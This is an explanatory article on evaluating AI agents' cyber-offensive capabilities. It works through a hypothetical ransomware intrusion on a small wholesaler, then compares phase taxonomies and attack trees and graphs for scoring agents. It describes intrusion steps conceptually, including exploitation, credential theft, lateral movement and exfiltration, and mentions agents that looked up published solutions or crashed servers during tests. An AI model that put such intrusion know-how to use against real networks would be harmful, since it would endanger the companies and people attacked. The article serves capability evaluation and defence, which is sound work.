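# Splitting a Cyber Intrusion into Separately Tested Capabilities

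## What an intrusion consists of and why assessors split it up

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with whatever the intruder does once inside. It nearly always takes many steps. The attacker has to choose a victim, get in, find out what the network contains, reach the machines that matter and then steal or destroy something, and most of these steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Assessors at AI companies, government institutes, universities and security firms want to know how much of this work an AI system could do. Many of them divide the intrusion into phases, each with its own goal, and then test the necessary sub-capabilities one at a time. A sub-capability is an ability that a test can isolate and score, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw. These scores alone do not establish whether the system could carry out an intrusion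 from beginning to end, and the main question about the method is how much they help to establish it.

### A ransomware attack on a small company

Suppose a wholesaler of plumbing parts has forty employees and a customer portal, a web application through which builders place orders. The portal runs on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. The company's internal network sits behind that server and contains a file server, a customer database, a backup server and the machine that manages all user accounts.

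The criminal group that attacks the wholesaler starts with a vulnerability, an error in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. The maker of the portal software has just announced one and released a fix, which the wholesaler has not installed. The group, which has never heard of the wholesaler, scans the internet for servers still running the old version and finds several hundred. It then does target research, looking up what each company sells, how large it is and whether it could pay a ransom. It also sets up its attack infrastructure: rented servers, internet addresses and accounts under false names, which it can use to run the attack and receive stolen data.

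The group gets in with an exploit, a piece of code or a specially built input that takes advantage of the vulnerability. The portal server now runs the group's commands, which gives the group a foothold, its first working access inside the target network. The foothold is weak because the commands run under the web application's own account, which can read the portal's files and little else. The group then uses a second flaw, in the server's configuration, to gain administrator rights over the server (privilege escalation). Next, it installs a small program that contacts one of the rented servers every few minutes to collect instructions and return results. This channel is called command and control. The program also starts again whenever the server restarts, so the group keeps its access (persistence).

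The group finds credentials in a settings file on the portal server. They are the username and password of a technician who set up the portal two years ago and used the same password on the file server. Using access to one machine to reach others on the same network is called lateral movement. After two such moves, the group controls the machine that manages the accounts, and therefore the whole network. It copies the customer records and the payroll to its own storage, which is called exfiltration. Then it deletes the backups, encrypts every machine it can reach and leaves a note demanding that the wholesaler pay to get its files back and to keep the group from publishing them.

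Real cases follow much the same course, at very different speeds. The DFIR Report's *Confluence Exploit Leads to LockBit Ransomware* (2025) describes attackers who broke into an exposed server running Confluence, a program for shared company documents. Within about two hours, they had moved to other machines, copied data to cloud storage and encrypted the network. In 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, investigated an intrusion at a federal agency. The intruders got in through a mapping server eleven days after the vulnerability they used was announced, reached two more servers and went unnoticed for three weeks.

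Attackers also do not have to perform every phase themselves. CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025, updated August 2026), an advisory on the Medusa ransomware group, describes payments of $100 to $1 million to "initial access brokers", criminals who obtain access to networks and sell it. The wholesaler's attackers could have bought their foothold and skipped the exploit.

Security specialists have drawn up several standard lists of phases. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behaviour, currently lists fifteen attacker goals. One of them, stealth, applies throughout the story above, because the group has to avoid notice from the first scan until the encryption starts.

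### How assessors test an AI agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To test whether it can carry out an attack, assessors build an agent by connecting the model to tools, such as a command line, and running it in a loop. The model generates a command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the output, and the model generates the next command based on that output. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treat this feedback loop as the defining feature of agent evaluations.

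*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The agent works from a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the usual security tools. A private network connects it only to a second virtual machine, the target. The researchers tell the agent that it is a specialist conducting an authorised test, and give it the target's address and the answer format. The agent can search the web, but the researchers filter out published solutions. After each run, they restore both machines to a clean state so that nothing left from one attempt affects the next.

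Evaluators give each run a budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that AISI and others cap the turns in the loop, the running time, the money spent or the number of tokens, which are the word fragments a model reads and writes. Caps keep tests affordable and make models comparable, but they also make failure ambiguous, because an agent that stops at its cap may have been stuck or close to success. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore recommends plotting success against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. How the budget is divided also matters, because one long attempt gives the agent room to notice and repair mistakes, while several short ones give it more fresh starts.

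The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so assessors repeat the run and report a success rate. They calculate this rate in different ways. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what attacking and defending agents cost to run, averages results over three independent runs of each challenge. Earlier comparisons discussed in *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small security model, used pass@3, which counts a challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that solves every challenge in exactly one run out of three would score 33% by averaging and 100% under pass@3. The more useful figure depends on the attack. The criminals who scan for unrepaired portals lose little by failing against hundreds of companies, so one success is enough for them. Inside the wholesaler's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm and end the intrusion.

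### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most tests of single skills are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format that comes from hacking competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the solver connects to a vulnerable server on which the designers have hidden a string of text, the flag, and scores by retrieving it. A program can grade thousands of attempts because it only has to compare two strings. Public competitions also supply a human baseline, because hundreds of people have already tried the same challenges. In the wholesaler's case, a CTF designer might copy only the portal server and put the flag in a file that only an administrator can open. That would be an atomic task, a self-contained test of one skill on one problem.

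CTF tasks leave out much of a real intrusion. According to Ghanem, they usually consist of a few small Linux systems that can all reach one another, with few false leads and no one watching for intruders. A captured flag is also only indirect evidence of the skill being tested. Hamin and Edelman found that some agents had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had crashed a server instead of exploiting the particular flaw the task specified.

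A cyber range is larger. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. A range for the wholesaler would contain all of its machines, with barriers between them, ordinary documents on the file server and the technician's forgotten password. Assessors can use it for an end-to-end run, in which the agent must get from a given start to a final objective without help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Even this range is easier than many real networks, because it has no active defenders and the agent isn't penalised for actions that would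 trigger an alert.

### Reasons for testing the parts separately

Assessors also use atomic tasks partly because a range, though closer to a real intrusion, is expensive to build. According to Ghanem, a good range needs several operating systems, firewalls between machines, monitoring software and a coherent trail of clues from one machine to the next, which automatic generators produce badly. The people who can build all this are mostly busy defending real networks. Time is also short, because AISI often has only brief access to a new model before its release. An atomic task needs only one or two machines. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run on such a task cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so ten runs on each of fifty tasks would cost about $5,000.

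Separate scores also help explain failures. If an agent attacks the simulated wholesaler ten times and never encrypts anything, it may have failed to exploit the portal, or it may have reached the file server every time and then run out of budget. For this reason, Al-Kaswan and colleagues call a solved-or-unsolved score too coarse and give credit for checkpoints such as identifying a service or recovering a password. *CT0* breaks 40 CTF challenges into 171 subtasks, which makes a small model's progress measurable.

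However, an agent can miss a checkpoint without lacking the skill it is meant to test. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task meant to test whether an agent remembers a piece of information and uses it later. An agent that never finds the information fails the task, but its failure is not evidence of a poor memory. Similarly, ten runs that all end at the wholesaler's portal provide no information about the agent's skill at lateral movement. To test that skill, an assessor has to start some runs with a foothold already inside the network.

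Testing the parts separately can also give earlier warning. An agent that cannot complete the whole attack has an end-to-end success rate of zero, whether it fails at every step or only one. Its scores on the parts can rise long before it completes a whole attack. AI companies have built this idea into their safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, for example, provides for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, to check whether a model is approaching a level of capability that the company considers dangerous. However, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of isolated skills make emerging risks harder to see early, because they omit the work of turning a foothold into control of many machines. Both points seem right, but in different situations. Part scores give the earlier signal when the missing ability is one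 that somebody has thought to test. If the last obstacle is joining the steps together, only longer runs will show an agent getting past it.

Finally, defenders can act on results for a phase more easily than on a general score. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, point out that a company can't learn what to buy or change from a high score in a CTF on reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They propose asking which phases AI would make cheaper for attackers. If the answer were lateral movement, the wholesaler would have good reason to put barriers between its portal and its file server. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly advises its members to describe concrete attacks stage by stage and look for the points where an attacker would need AI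 or gain a large advantage from it.

### Three difficulties

Results on separate tasks may not show how well an agent would carry out a whole intrusion. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, calls single-task tests very useful but insufficient in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, because real operations chain many tasks together. The wholesaler's attackers have to work out for themselves that the password in the settings file matters and that they should try it on the file server first. An atomic task on lateral movement would probably give the agent the password and name the machine, so it wouldn't test those decisions. Separate tests can also understate how useful an agent would be to attackers. An agent that cannot write exploits would do badly on that part of the test, but a group that buys its access from a broker could still use the agent for everything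 that follows.

Errors may also compound, since an agent that usually succeeds at each step can still fail at most long sequences of steps. How much this hinders an attacker depends on whether the agent can notice a mistake and try again.

Some phases may also go untested. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) names evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence as phases that existing evaluations often overlook. A test's design can create such gaps unintentionally. AISI's ranges, as Ghanem described them in early 2025, started with the agent already inside, so they could not measure how well it would find a victim or break through a portal. A range without defenders cannot measure stealth in any phase. An untested phase produces no low score to alert the reader, and an assessor who averages the available results in effect assumes that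 the agent handles the missing phase about as well as the others.

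## Choosing a list of phases: the Cyber Kill Chain, ATT&amp;CK and the Unified Kill Chain

An assessor needs a list of phases to notice that one has gone untested. Security specialists wrote the three best-known lists, the Cyber Kill Chain, ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain, to help people defend networks, and all three predate the testing of AI agents. They divide the attack on the wholesaler differently, so the choice of list affects which parts get their own test and, if the assessor averages the scores, how much each part counts.

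### The Cyber Kill Chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, described the Cyber Kill Chain while working at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They took the term from the US military, which uses "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to assessing the effects of an attack on it. Their version has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: researching and choosing targets.
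2. Weaponization: combining an exploit with a remote-access program in something the attacker can send, such as a PDF file.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: making the attacker's code run, through a software flaw or by tricking a user.
5. Installation: placing a program on the machine that keeps the access open.
6. Command and control: opening a channel through which the attacker can operate the machine.
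7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do, usually copying data out. Moving to other machines also belongs here.

The Cyber Kill Chain was designed for defenders. For each stage, a company lists its measures for detecting, blocking, slowing or deceiving the attacker, and the gaps in the list show where it should spend money. Hutchins and colleagues argue that an attacker has to get through every stage, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain".

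Their evidence is a series of malicious emails that Lockheed Martin's security team intercepted in March 2009. The first two, sent a day apart, carried PDF files that exploited a known flaw in Adobe's software. The third came almost three weeks later and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw Microsoft did not yet know about, so no fix existed. The defenders still stopped it on delivery because the attackers had been careless at other stages of the intrusion. They had sent it through the same internet address as the second email and put the same backdoor inside it.

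This supports the claim that breaking a link stops a single attempt, but it doesn't necessarily stop the attacker. The same attackers came back twice within three weeks, and Hutchins and colleagues expect such groups to keep trying and adjusting. This matters for reading test scores, because an agent that scores zero on one stage may still be able to carry out an intrusion if the attacker has a way round that stage, such as buying access from a broker. The chain makes this easy to overlook. Attack trees and attack graphs are better suited to showing such alternative routes.

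Critics have also objected to the list's emphasis on getting in. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes Patrick Reidy, who, speaking about the FBI's work on insiders, found the model excellent for external attacks but a poor fit for threats from a company's own staff. It also quotes the security writer Giora Engel, who thought the model reinforced an old habit of guarding the perimeter and looking for malware. The wholesaler's case supports these criticisms, because six of the seven stages are over once the group has a working channel to the portal server, before it has touched the file server, the customer database or the backups.

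### ATT&CK

ATT&CK began with the later part of an intrusion. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), MITRE started it in 2013 for exercises that assumed the attackers had already broken in. One team imitated known attackers inside a monitored part of MITRE's own network, and another team tried to detect them. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics.

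A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, a technique is a general way of reaching it, and a procedure is a specific way an attacker has carried out the technique. When the wholesaler's attackers open a settings file and find the technician's password, the tactic is Credential Access. The technique is looking for credentials stored without protection, and the procedure is what this group did on this server, including the commands it used. One procedure can involve several techniques.

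MITRE labels each technique with one or more tactics. A scheduled task, for example, may help an attacker keep access or gain higher privileges. Similar actions can also fall under different tactics depending on the attacker's purpose. In an example from Strom and colleagues, deleting files to remove traces is evading defenders, while deleting them to hurt the owner is what ATT&CK calls Impact. A grader who sees only that a file has disappeared can't tell which phase to credit.

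ATT&CK usually appears as a table with one column per tactic, arranged roughly from planning to damage. But MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the tactics have no fixed order and that an intrusion need not include all of them, because the attacker's goals change along the way. The wholesaler's attackers gained administrator rights before they made their access permanent. Another group might do the reverse, or never need higher rights.

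MITRE has added tactics to ATT&CK as it widened the list's scope and drew finer distinctions. It split Collection from Exfiltration because attackers often gather data well before they send it out, and defenders can detect the two activities in different places. It added Impact only in 2019, because the early list dealt mainly with information theft and didn't cover ransomware or the deliberate destruction of data. MITRE later brought preparations for an attack into the main list as Reconnaissance and Resource Development, bringing the total to fourteen tactics.

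There are now fifteen tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that in April 2026, version 19 split Defense Evasion into Stealth (hiding or looking normal) and Defense Impairment (breaking the tools that defenders rely on). The current version, v20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, keeps the same tactics and contains 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (narrower variants of techniques).

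Such changes make it harder to compare results over time. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how users of its security software can relabel detection rules that still carry the retired Defense Evasion tactic. Assessors need to relabel their older results too. A 2025 score for Defense Evasion has no direct equivalent in v19, because a task in which the agent disguises its program now belongs under Stealth, while one in which it switches off the antivirus software belongs under Defense Impairment. Assessors should therefore state the ATT&CK version with any score by tactic.

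Some tactics also contain far more techniques than others. A list from before the split, compiled by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, had 44 techniques under Defense Evasion and nine under Lateral Movement. An assessor who wrote one task per technique would therefore produce almost five times as many tests of evasion as of lateral movement. These counts reflect how finely MITRE has described each kind of behaviour and don't measure how difficult it is or how much it matters to an attack.

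### The Unified Kill Chain

Pols, in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, tried to combine the two approaches. (Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.) The result, which Microsoft dates to 2017, has eighteen phases drawn from both the Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK. They fall into three parts:

- Getting in: reconnaissance, resource development, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defense evasion, and command and control.
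- Moving through the network: pivoting (sending traffic through a captured machine to reach others behind it), discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access and lateral movement.
- Acting on the objective: collection, exfiltration, impact and objectives, the last of these being the attacker's wider purpose, such as money.

Each part is a loop that the attacker may repeat several times. The wholesaler's attackers might try several exploits before one works on the portal. Once inside, they look around, gain privileges, find credentials, move to another machine and start looking around again. *Unified Kill Chain*, a set of notes on Pols's later white paper, points out that a failed tactic may ruin the attempt at one part, but that the attacker can change tactics and try again. If the first machine gives access to what the attacker wants, the attacker can skip the middle part.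 If the wholesaler had kept its customer records on the portal server, the group could have stolen them without lateral movement.

The loops are the model's most useful addition for an assessor. A score for one move between two machines covers one turn of the middle loop, and the attack on the wholesaler needed two. On the second turn, the agent has to work from a different machine with different rights and keep track of a longer record of commands and results, so its success on the first turn is only partial evidence that it would succeed on the second.

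### The three lists applied to the wholesaler

| Step in the attack | Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans for unrepaired portals and looks up their owners | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Rents servers and opens accounts under false names | No stage of its own | Resource Development | Resource development |
| Prepares the exploit | Weaponization | Resource Development | Resource development |
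| Sends the exploit to the portal, which runs the group's commands | Delivery, Exploitation | Initial Access, Execution | Delivery, exploitation |
| Gains administrator rights over the server | No stage of its own | Privilege Escalation | Privilege escalation |
| Installs a program that survives a restart | Installation | Persistence | Persistence |
| Controls the program from a rented server | Command and control | Command and Control | Command and control |
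| Finds the technician's password | Actions on objectives | Credential Access | Credential access |
| Moves to the file server and then to the machine that manages the accounts | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | Lateral movement, in two turns of the loop |
| Copies customer records and payroll | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration | Collection, exfiltration |
| Deletes backups and encrypts the machines | Actions on objectives | Impact | Impact |
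| Demands a ransom | Actions on objectives | Impact | Objectives |
| Avoids notice throughout | No stage of its own | Stealth | Defense evasion |

The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK differ most in the second half of the attack. The Kill Chain treats everything from the discovery of the password onwards as a single stage, while ATT&CK spreads it over five tactics. The Kill Chain is more detailed at the start, where it separates delivery from exploitation. That separation made sense for emails, which sit in an inbox until somebody opens the attachment, but on the wholesaler's portal a single request to the server accomplishes both steps.

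Preparation and concealment are harder to place. The Kill Chain has no stage for renting servers or avoiding detection, although the defenders' whole plan depends on detection. The Unified Kill Chain covers both, but it puts evasion in its first part and privilege escalation in its second. The wholesaler's attackers need to evade detection until the end and to gain higher privileges before they have finished getting in.

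These differences can change a result considerably. Suppose an agent scores 90% on every phase up to and including command and control, and 10% on every later phase. It averages 79% over the Kill Chain's seven stages, only one of which comes after command and control, but 46% over the Unified Kill Chain's eighteen phases, ten of which do. Neither average is a good measure of the risk. An assessor who wants a single figure needs a reason for weighting the phases, such as the cost of each phase to an attacker, which is the central measure in Google DeepMind's study.

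The choice of list also affects what people pay attention to. Muller (2024) argues in *Cybersecurity in practice* that the Kill Chain has shaped both what security practitioners do and what they regard as a threat. It could affect assessors in the same way. An assessor who writes two tests for each of its seven stages will seem to have covered the whole intrusion, but twelve of the tests will be about getting in and only two about everything that happens afterwards.

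### Phases and skills

A phase describes what the attacker is trying to achieve at some point in the attack, and a skill is something the attacker can do. Phases and skills often don't match one to one. Writing short scripts could help the wholesaler's attackers in several phases, letting them check thousands of servers for the old portal software, search files for passwords, sort the stolen records and start the encryption on many machines at once. Lateral movement is a single phase but takes several skills, because the attacker has to work out what the technician's password gives access to, operate a remote login tool and avoid setting off an alarm.

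Low scores in five phases may therefore have a single cause. If an agent writes faulty scripts, it will fail in many phases, and a new model version that fixes this weakness could improve across the whole list. An assessor who treated the five failures as separate obstacles would overestimate how far the agent was from a complete attack.

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* starts from skills instead. Its first list has five main capabilities, which are gathering intelligence, developing malicious tools, using existing tools, staying hidden, and "infection vectors", meaning gaining access by finding and exploiting flaws or by deceiving people. A second list covers "cyber-strengths", rare advantages such as the ability to break common encryption. A third covers "domains", the settings in which attackers apply their skills, such as mobile phones or industrial control systems.

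The approach groups activities that phase lists separate. ATT&CK classes researching the wholesaler from outside as Reconnaissance and exploring its network from inside as Discovery, which are separate tactics. Irregular treats them as two branches of intelligence gathering, although it stresses that the work differs greatly in practice. It also treats tool use as a single capability that serves persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement, collection, exfiltration and impact.

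It also separates abilities that a single phase can combine. In April 2025, Irregular added a sub-capability for recognising known vulnerabilities and judging which are worth using, separate from discovering a new flaw or writing an exploit for one. The wholesaler's attackers did not need to discover the flaw, because the software maker had announced it, but they did need to find the companies that had not fixed it. A single score for "initial access" would mix these abilities.

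Irregular leaves planning, multi-step reasoning and orchestration out of its taxonomy because it considers them not specific to cybersecurity. It excludes general programming for a similar reason, because if coding counted for being helpful in attacks, a good command of English would count too, and the list would have no natural limit. This argument is sound for a catalogue of cyber skills, but an assessor who used the taxonomy as a complete checklist for a whole intrusion would miss planning, which the other abilities depend on. Irregular acknowledges that weak planning commonly holds AI systems back, and says it watches for this in its evaluations. None of the three phase lists has a phase for deciding what to do next either, so assessors have to test planning as well, whichever list they choose.

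### Choosing a list for a test

A phase is easiest to score if it has an observable start and end. Lateral movement starts when the agent can run commands on the portal server and ends when it can run them on the file server, and a program can check both. Reconnaissance has no clear end, because there is always more to learn about a company. Stealth has no start or end of its own, so it makes more sense to score it within every other phase, by recording whether the agent got caught, than to give it its own task in the sequence.

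The phases also have to be separable, so that the assessor can supply the results of earlier phases and start the test from there. This works for lateral movement because the designers can provide a foothold. It works badly for delivery and exploitation on the portal because the same request accomplishes both, so scoring them separately would count one success twice. It is better to merge such phases.

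The right level of detail depends on what the assessor wants to find out. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between broad models such as the Kill Chain, which do not describe individual actions, and databases of exploits, which are very detailed but contain little about when an attacker would use each exploit. ATT&CK's lower levels are still too detailed for most tests of AI agents. A large developer could easily run one small task for each of the 227 techniques, but designing and checking 227 good tasks would be much harder. For an attack like the one on the wholesaler, the tactics are a reasonable starting point, with some merged and the steps inside the network repeated for a second machine.

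Finally, the list has to fit the threat. An assessor worried about dishonest employees, who already have access, has little use for six stages about getting in. The Unified Kill Chain suits attacks that begin with a deceptive email because it makes social engineering a separate phase. ATT&CK is strongest where attackers behave as they have before, because MITRE compiles it largely from public reports of real incidents. Strom and colleagues note that most incidents never become public, and until recently nearly all of the public reports described human attackers. Version 20 adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that involve AI, but an AI agent may still find methods that no one has catalogued, and an assessor who scores only listed techniques would give it no credit for them.

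## Using attack trees and attack graphs when there is more than one route

In a phase list, a heading such as Initial Access covers exploiting the wholesaler's portal, buying access from a broker and sending an employee a deceptive email. The list doesn't show whether failing at one of these would end the intrusion. Attack trees and attack graphs are diagrams that show the alternatives, so an assessor can use them to work out how much a low score on one step reduces the attacker's overall chances.

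### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are the ways to do that: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Each of these can have branches of its own. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but all of them at an AND node. For example, a thief who wants to overhear the combination has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it.

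The analyst assigns values to the lowest nodes and works upwards. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its branches and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can use threats instead.

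The Cyber Kill Chain's principle that one mitigation breaks the chain therefore applies only to AND nodes. At an OR node, the defender has to block every branch.

### Probabilities for one route and for several

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish three ways in which an attacker's options can combine:

- AND: the attacker has to succeed at every step. The probabilities multiply, p₁ × p₂, where p₂ is the chance that step two works once step one has worked.
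- OR: one success is enough, and the attacker can try every option. If the attempts are independent, the probability is one minus the product of the failures, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
- CHOICE: one success is enough, but the attacker can try only one option. The probability is that of the option chosen, so an attacker who knows the odds gets the larger of p₁ and p₂.

Suppose the wholesaler's attackers want only the payroll, which is on the file server. On the portal route, they exploit the portal and then use the technician's password. On the email route, they get a sales clerk to open an attachment and then use the clerk's own connection to the file server. On either route, their AI agent succeeds at the first step with probability 0.5 and at the second with probability 0.8. If they may try only one route, they succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If they may try both, they fail only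 when both routes fail, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they succeed with probability 0.64.

A cyber range with only the portal route would therefore understate the attackers' chances. The error is worst when the agent is weak at a step on that route. An agent that could never exploit the portal would score zero in the range but still have a 0.40 chance against the wholesaler. The range would also exaggerate the effect of some improvements. If a new model exploited the portal every time, its range score would double from 0.40 to 0.80, while its chance against the wholesaler would rise from 0.64 to 0.88.

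Whether OR or CHOICE fits better depends on how much risk and effort a failed attempt involves. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, describes two models by Yager. In one, the attacker tries every available action until something works. Yager thought this was unrealistic in most situations and proposed another, in which the attacker picks the action most likely to succeed. His objection is reasonable for a well-monitored network. If half of all failures on the portal route alerted the wholesaler and ended the attack, the email route would add only 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the probability of success, for a total of 0.52. But many small companies have nobody monitoring their networks, and an agent can try again with little effort.

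*How hard can it be?* (2024) builds attack trees from the campaigns in ATT&CK, scores each tree by its most likely route, and treats the result as a safe upper bound. The bound holds only for an attacker with a single attempt. In this example, the score would be 0.40, well below the 0.64 chance of success for an attacker who can try again.

The OR formula can also give too high an answer, because routes are seldom fully independent. They may share a step, and *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives the example of a pickpocket who may succeed through skill or luck but has to walk up to the victim in either case. If the portal and email routes ended in the same 0.8 step, which either worked for both or failed for both, the probability would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The agent may also fail on both routes for the same reason, such as a habit of writing faulty scripts.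 If its failures always coincided, the extra route would add nothing and the probability would be 0.40 again. An assessor can check for this by running the agent on both routes many times and counting how often it fails on both.

### Attack graphs

Trees are awkward for modelling intrusions because attackers go back to machines they have already visited. Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998), point out that the fault trees used in safety engineering, which have the same structure as attack trees, can't represent an attacker who starts on one machine, hops to two others and returns to the first with higher privileges. In their attack graph, each node represents a state of the attack, which includes the machines the attacker has reached, the attacker's rights on them, and what the attacker has changed. Each edge is an action that leads from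 one state to another and can have a success probability, a time or a cost.

Sheyner and colleagues published a more formal version in 2002, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. It describes every action by its preconditions, the facts that have to be true before the attacker can take it, and its effects, the facts that are true afterwards. For the theft of the payroll, the actions might be these:

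| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the portal | The portal runs the old software and accepts connections from the internet | Commands on the portal server |
| Buy access from a broker | A broker has access for sale | Commands on the portal server |
| Read the settings file | Commands on the portal server | The technician's password |
| Log in as the technician | The password, and a connection from the portal server to the file server | Access to the file server |
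| Email the sales clerk | The clerk opens the attachment | Commands on the clerk's computer |
| Use the clerk's connection | Commands on the clerk's computer | Access to the file server |
| Copy the payroll | Access to the file server | The payroll |

An analyst draws the graph by connecting two actions wherever the effect of one is a precondition of the other. Exploiting the portal and buying access both lead to the settings file and on to the technician's login. The email leads to the clerk's computer. The two branches meet at the file server, and a single action leads from there to the payroll.

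Software can make these connections. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) uses 24 general rules of this kind. Under the rule that covers the portal, an attacker can run commands on a machine with a program's rights if that program has a suitable flaw, is running on the machine, and can be reached by the attacker over the network. Scanners on each machine supply most of the facts, and the software uses them to derive everything an attacker could reach.

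### Reading a graph as an assessor

Every route to the payroll ends with copying it from the file server, so the agent's overall chance of success can't be higher than its success rate on that step. If the agent managed the step only 30% of the time, its overall chance would fall from 0.64 to about 0.19, and adding more ways in could not raise it above 0.30.

A program can find such steps by removing actions from the graph and checking whether the attacker can still reach the goal. Sheyner and colleagues did this for a small network with two target machines and four possible actions. Three of the actions were essential to the intruder's success. The fourth, an exploit against a remote login service, was avoidable, but an intruder who skipped it always set off the alarm. Whether a step is avoidable can therefore depend on whether the goal includes going unnoticed. An assessor who uses a range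 without defenders may class a step as avoidable when a careful attacker would need it.

In the wholesaler's case, neither exploiting the portal nor finding the technician's password is necessary. The table omits administrator rights over the portal server because the web application's account can read the portal's settings file. A low score on privilege escalation would therefore be weak evidence about whether an attacker could steal the payroll, though it might matter for a group that wanted to encrypt the whole network.

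Every route begins with the exploit, the purchase or the email, but none of the three is essential. Sheyner and colleagues call such a group of actions a critical set, because blocking all of them stops the attack. To argue that its model couldn't get attackers into the wholesaler's network, a company needs low scores on the whole set, not just on exploits. However, no test of the model covers the purchase, which takes money rather than skill.

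The graph also shows where a test can start and what the assessor has to supply. A test of the technician's login can begin with the agent on the portal server, but the assessor has to supply both the password and a working connection to the file server. If the assessor forgets the connection, the agent will fail however skilled it is.

### Paths that models find for themselves

Schneier warned that whoever draws an attack tree may always have forgotten an attack. AISI's test of its own cloud systems is a good example. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its staff spent two weeks using several models to look for misconfigurations in a separate staging copy of its research platform that held no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access on a developer's virtual machine and tried to reach other people's data or credentials.

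The AISI exercise uncovered an attack path that nobody had planted, with five independent steps leading from an ordinary user's account to other users' work and data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. If they had drawn an attack graph beforehand, they would presumably have left this path out, and an assessor who scored only the routes on the graph would have given the model no credit for finding it. AISI gave the attacker a foothold, so the exercise didn't test the start of an intrusion.

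Models can also help to draw the graph. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Singapore Armed Forces built to prepare attack paths for defence exercises. The system has full access to the network. Scripts and language models first record what software each machine runs and which machines can reach one another. The system then searches the internet for published exploits and tries each one separately against its target, from a machine in the same part of the network, so that a firewall can't cause a misleading failure. The exploits that work become the edges of the graph. Finally, the system searches for a path by carrying out the exploits in sequence, backtracking to try another when one fails.

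The system produced working paths in a 46-machine network. It cut preparation time from months to days, and participants in the exercise rated its scenarios about as highly as those written by experts. However, its scenarios compromised only three or four machines, compared with 11 and 28 in the experts' scenarios, and included no persistence. Because the system starts with a complete map of the network, its success doesn't show that an agent without one could find the same paths.

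Testing the edges matters because language models can misjudge them when they assess them without testing. In *CISAF* (2025), a study of research computing systems, a language model labeled 226 attack techniques across three graphs as at least partly open to an attacker, and a human evaluator disagreed with 124 of those labels. A graph built from the model's labels would have contained many routes that don't exist.

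### Costs, and when a phase list is better

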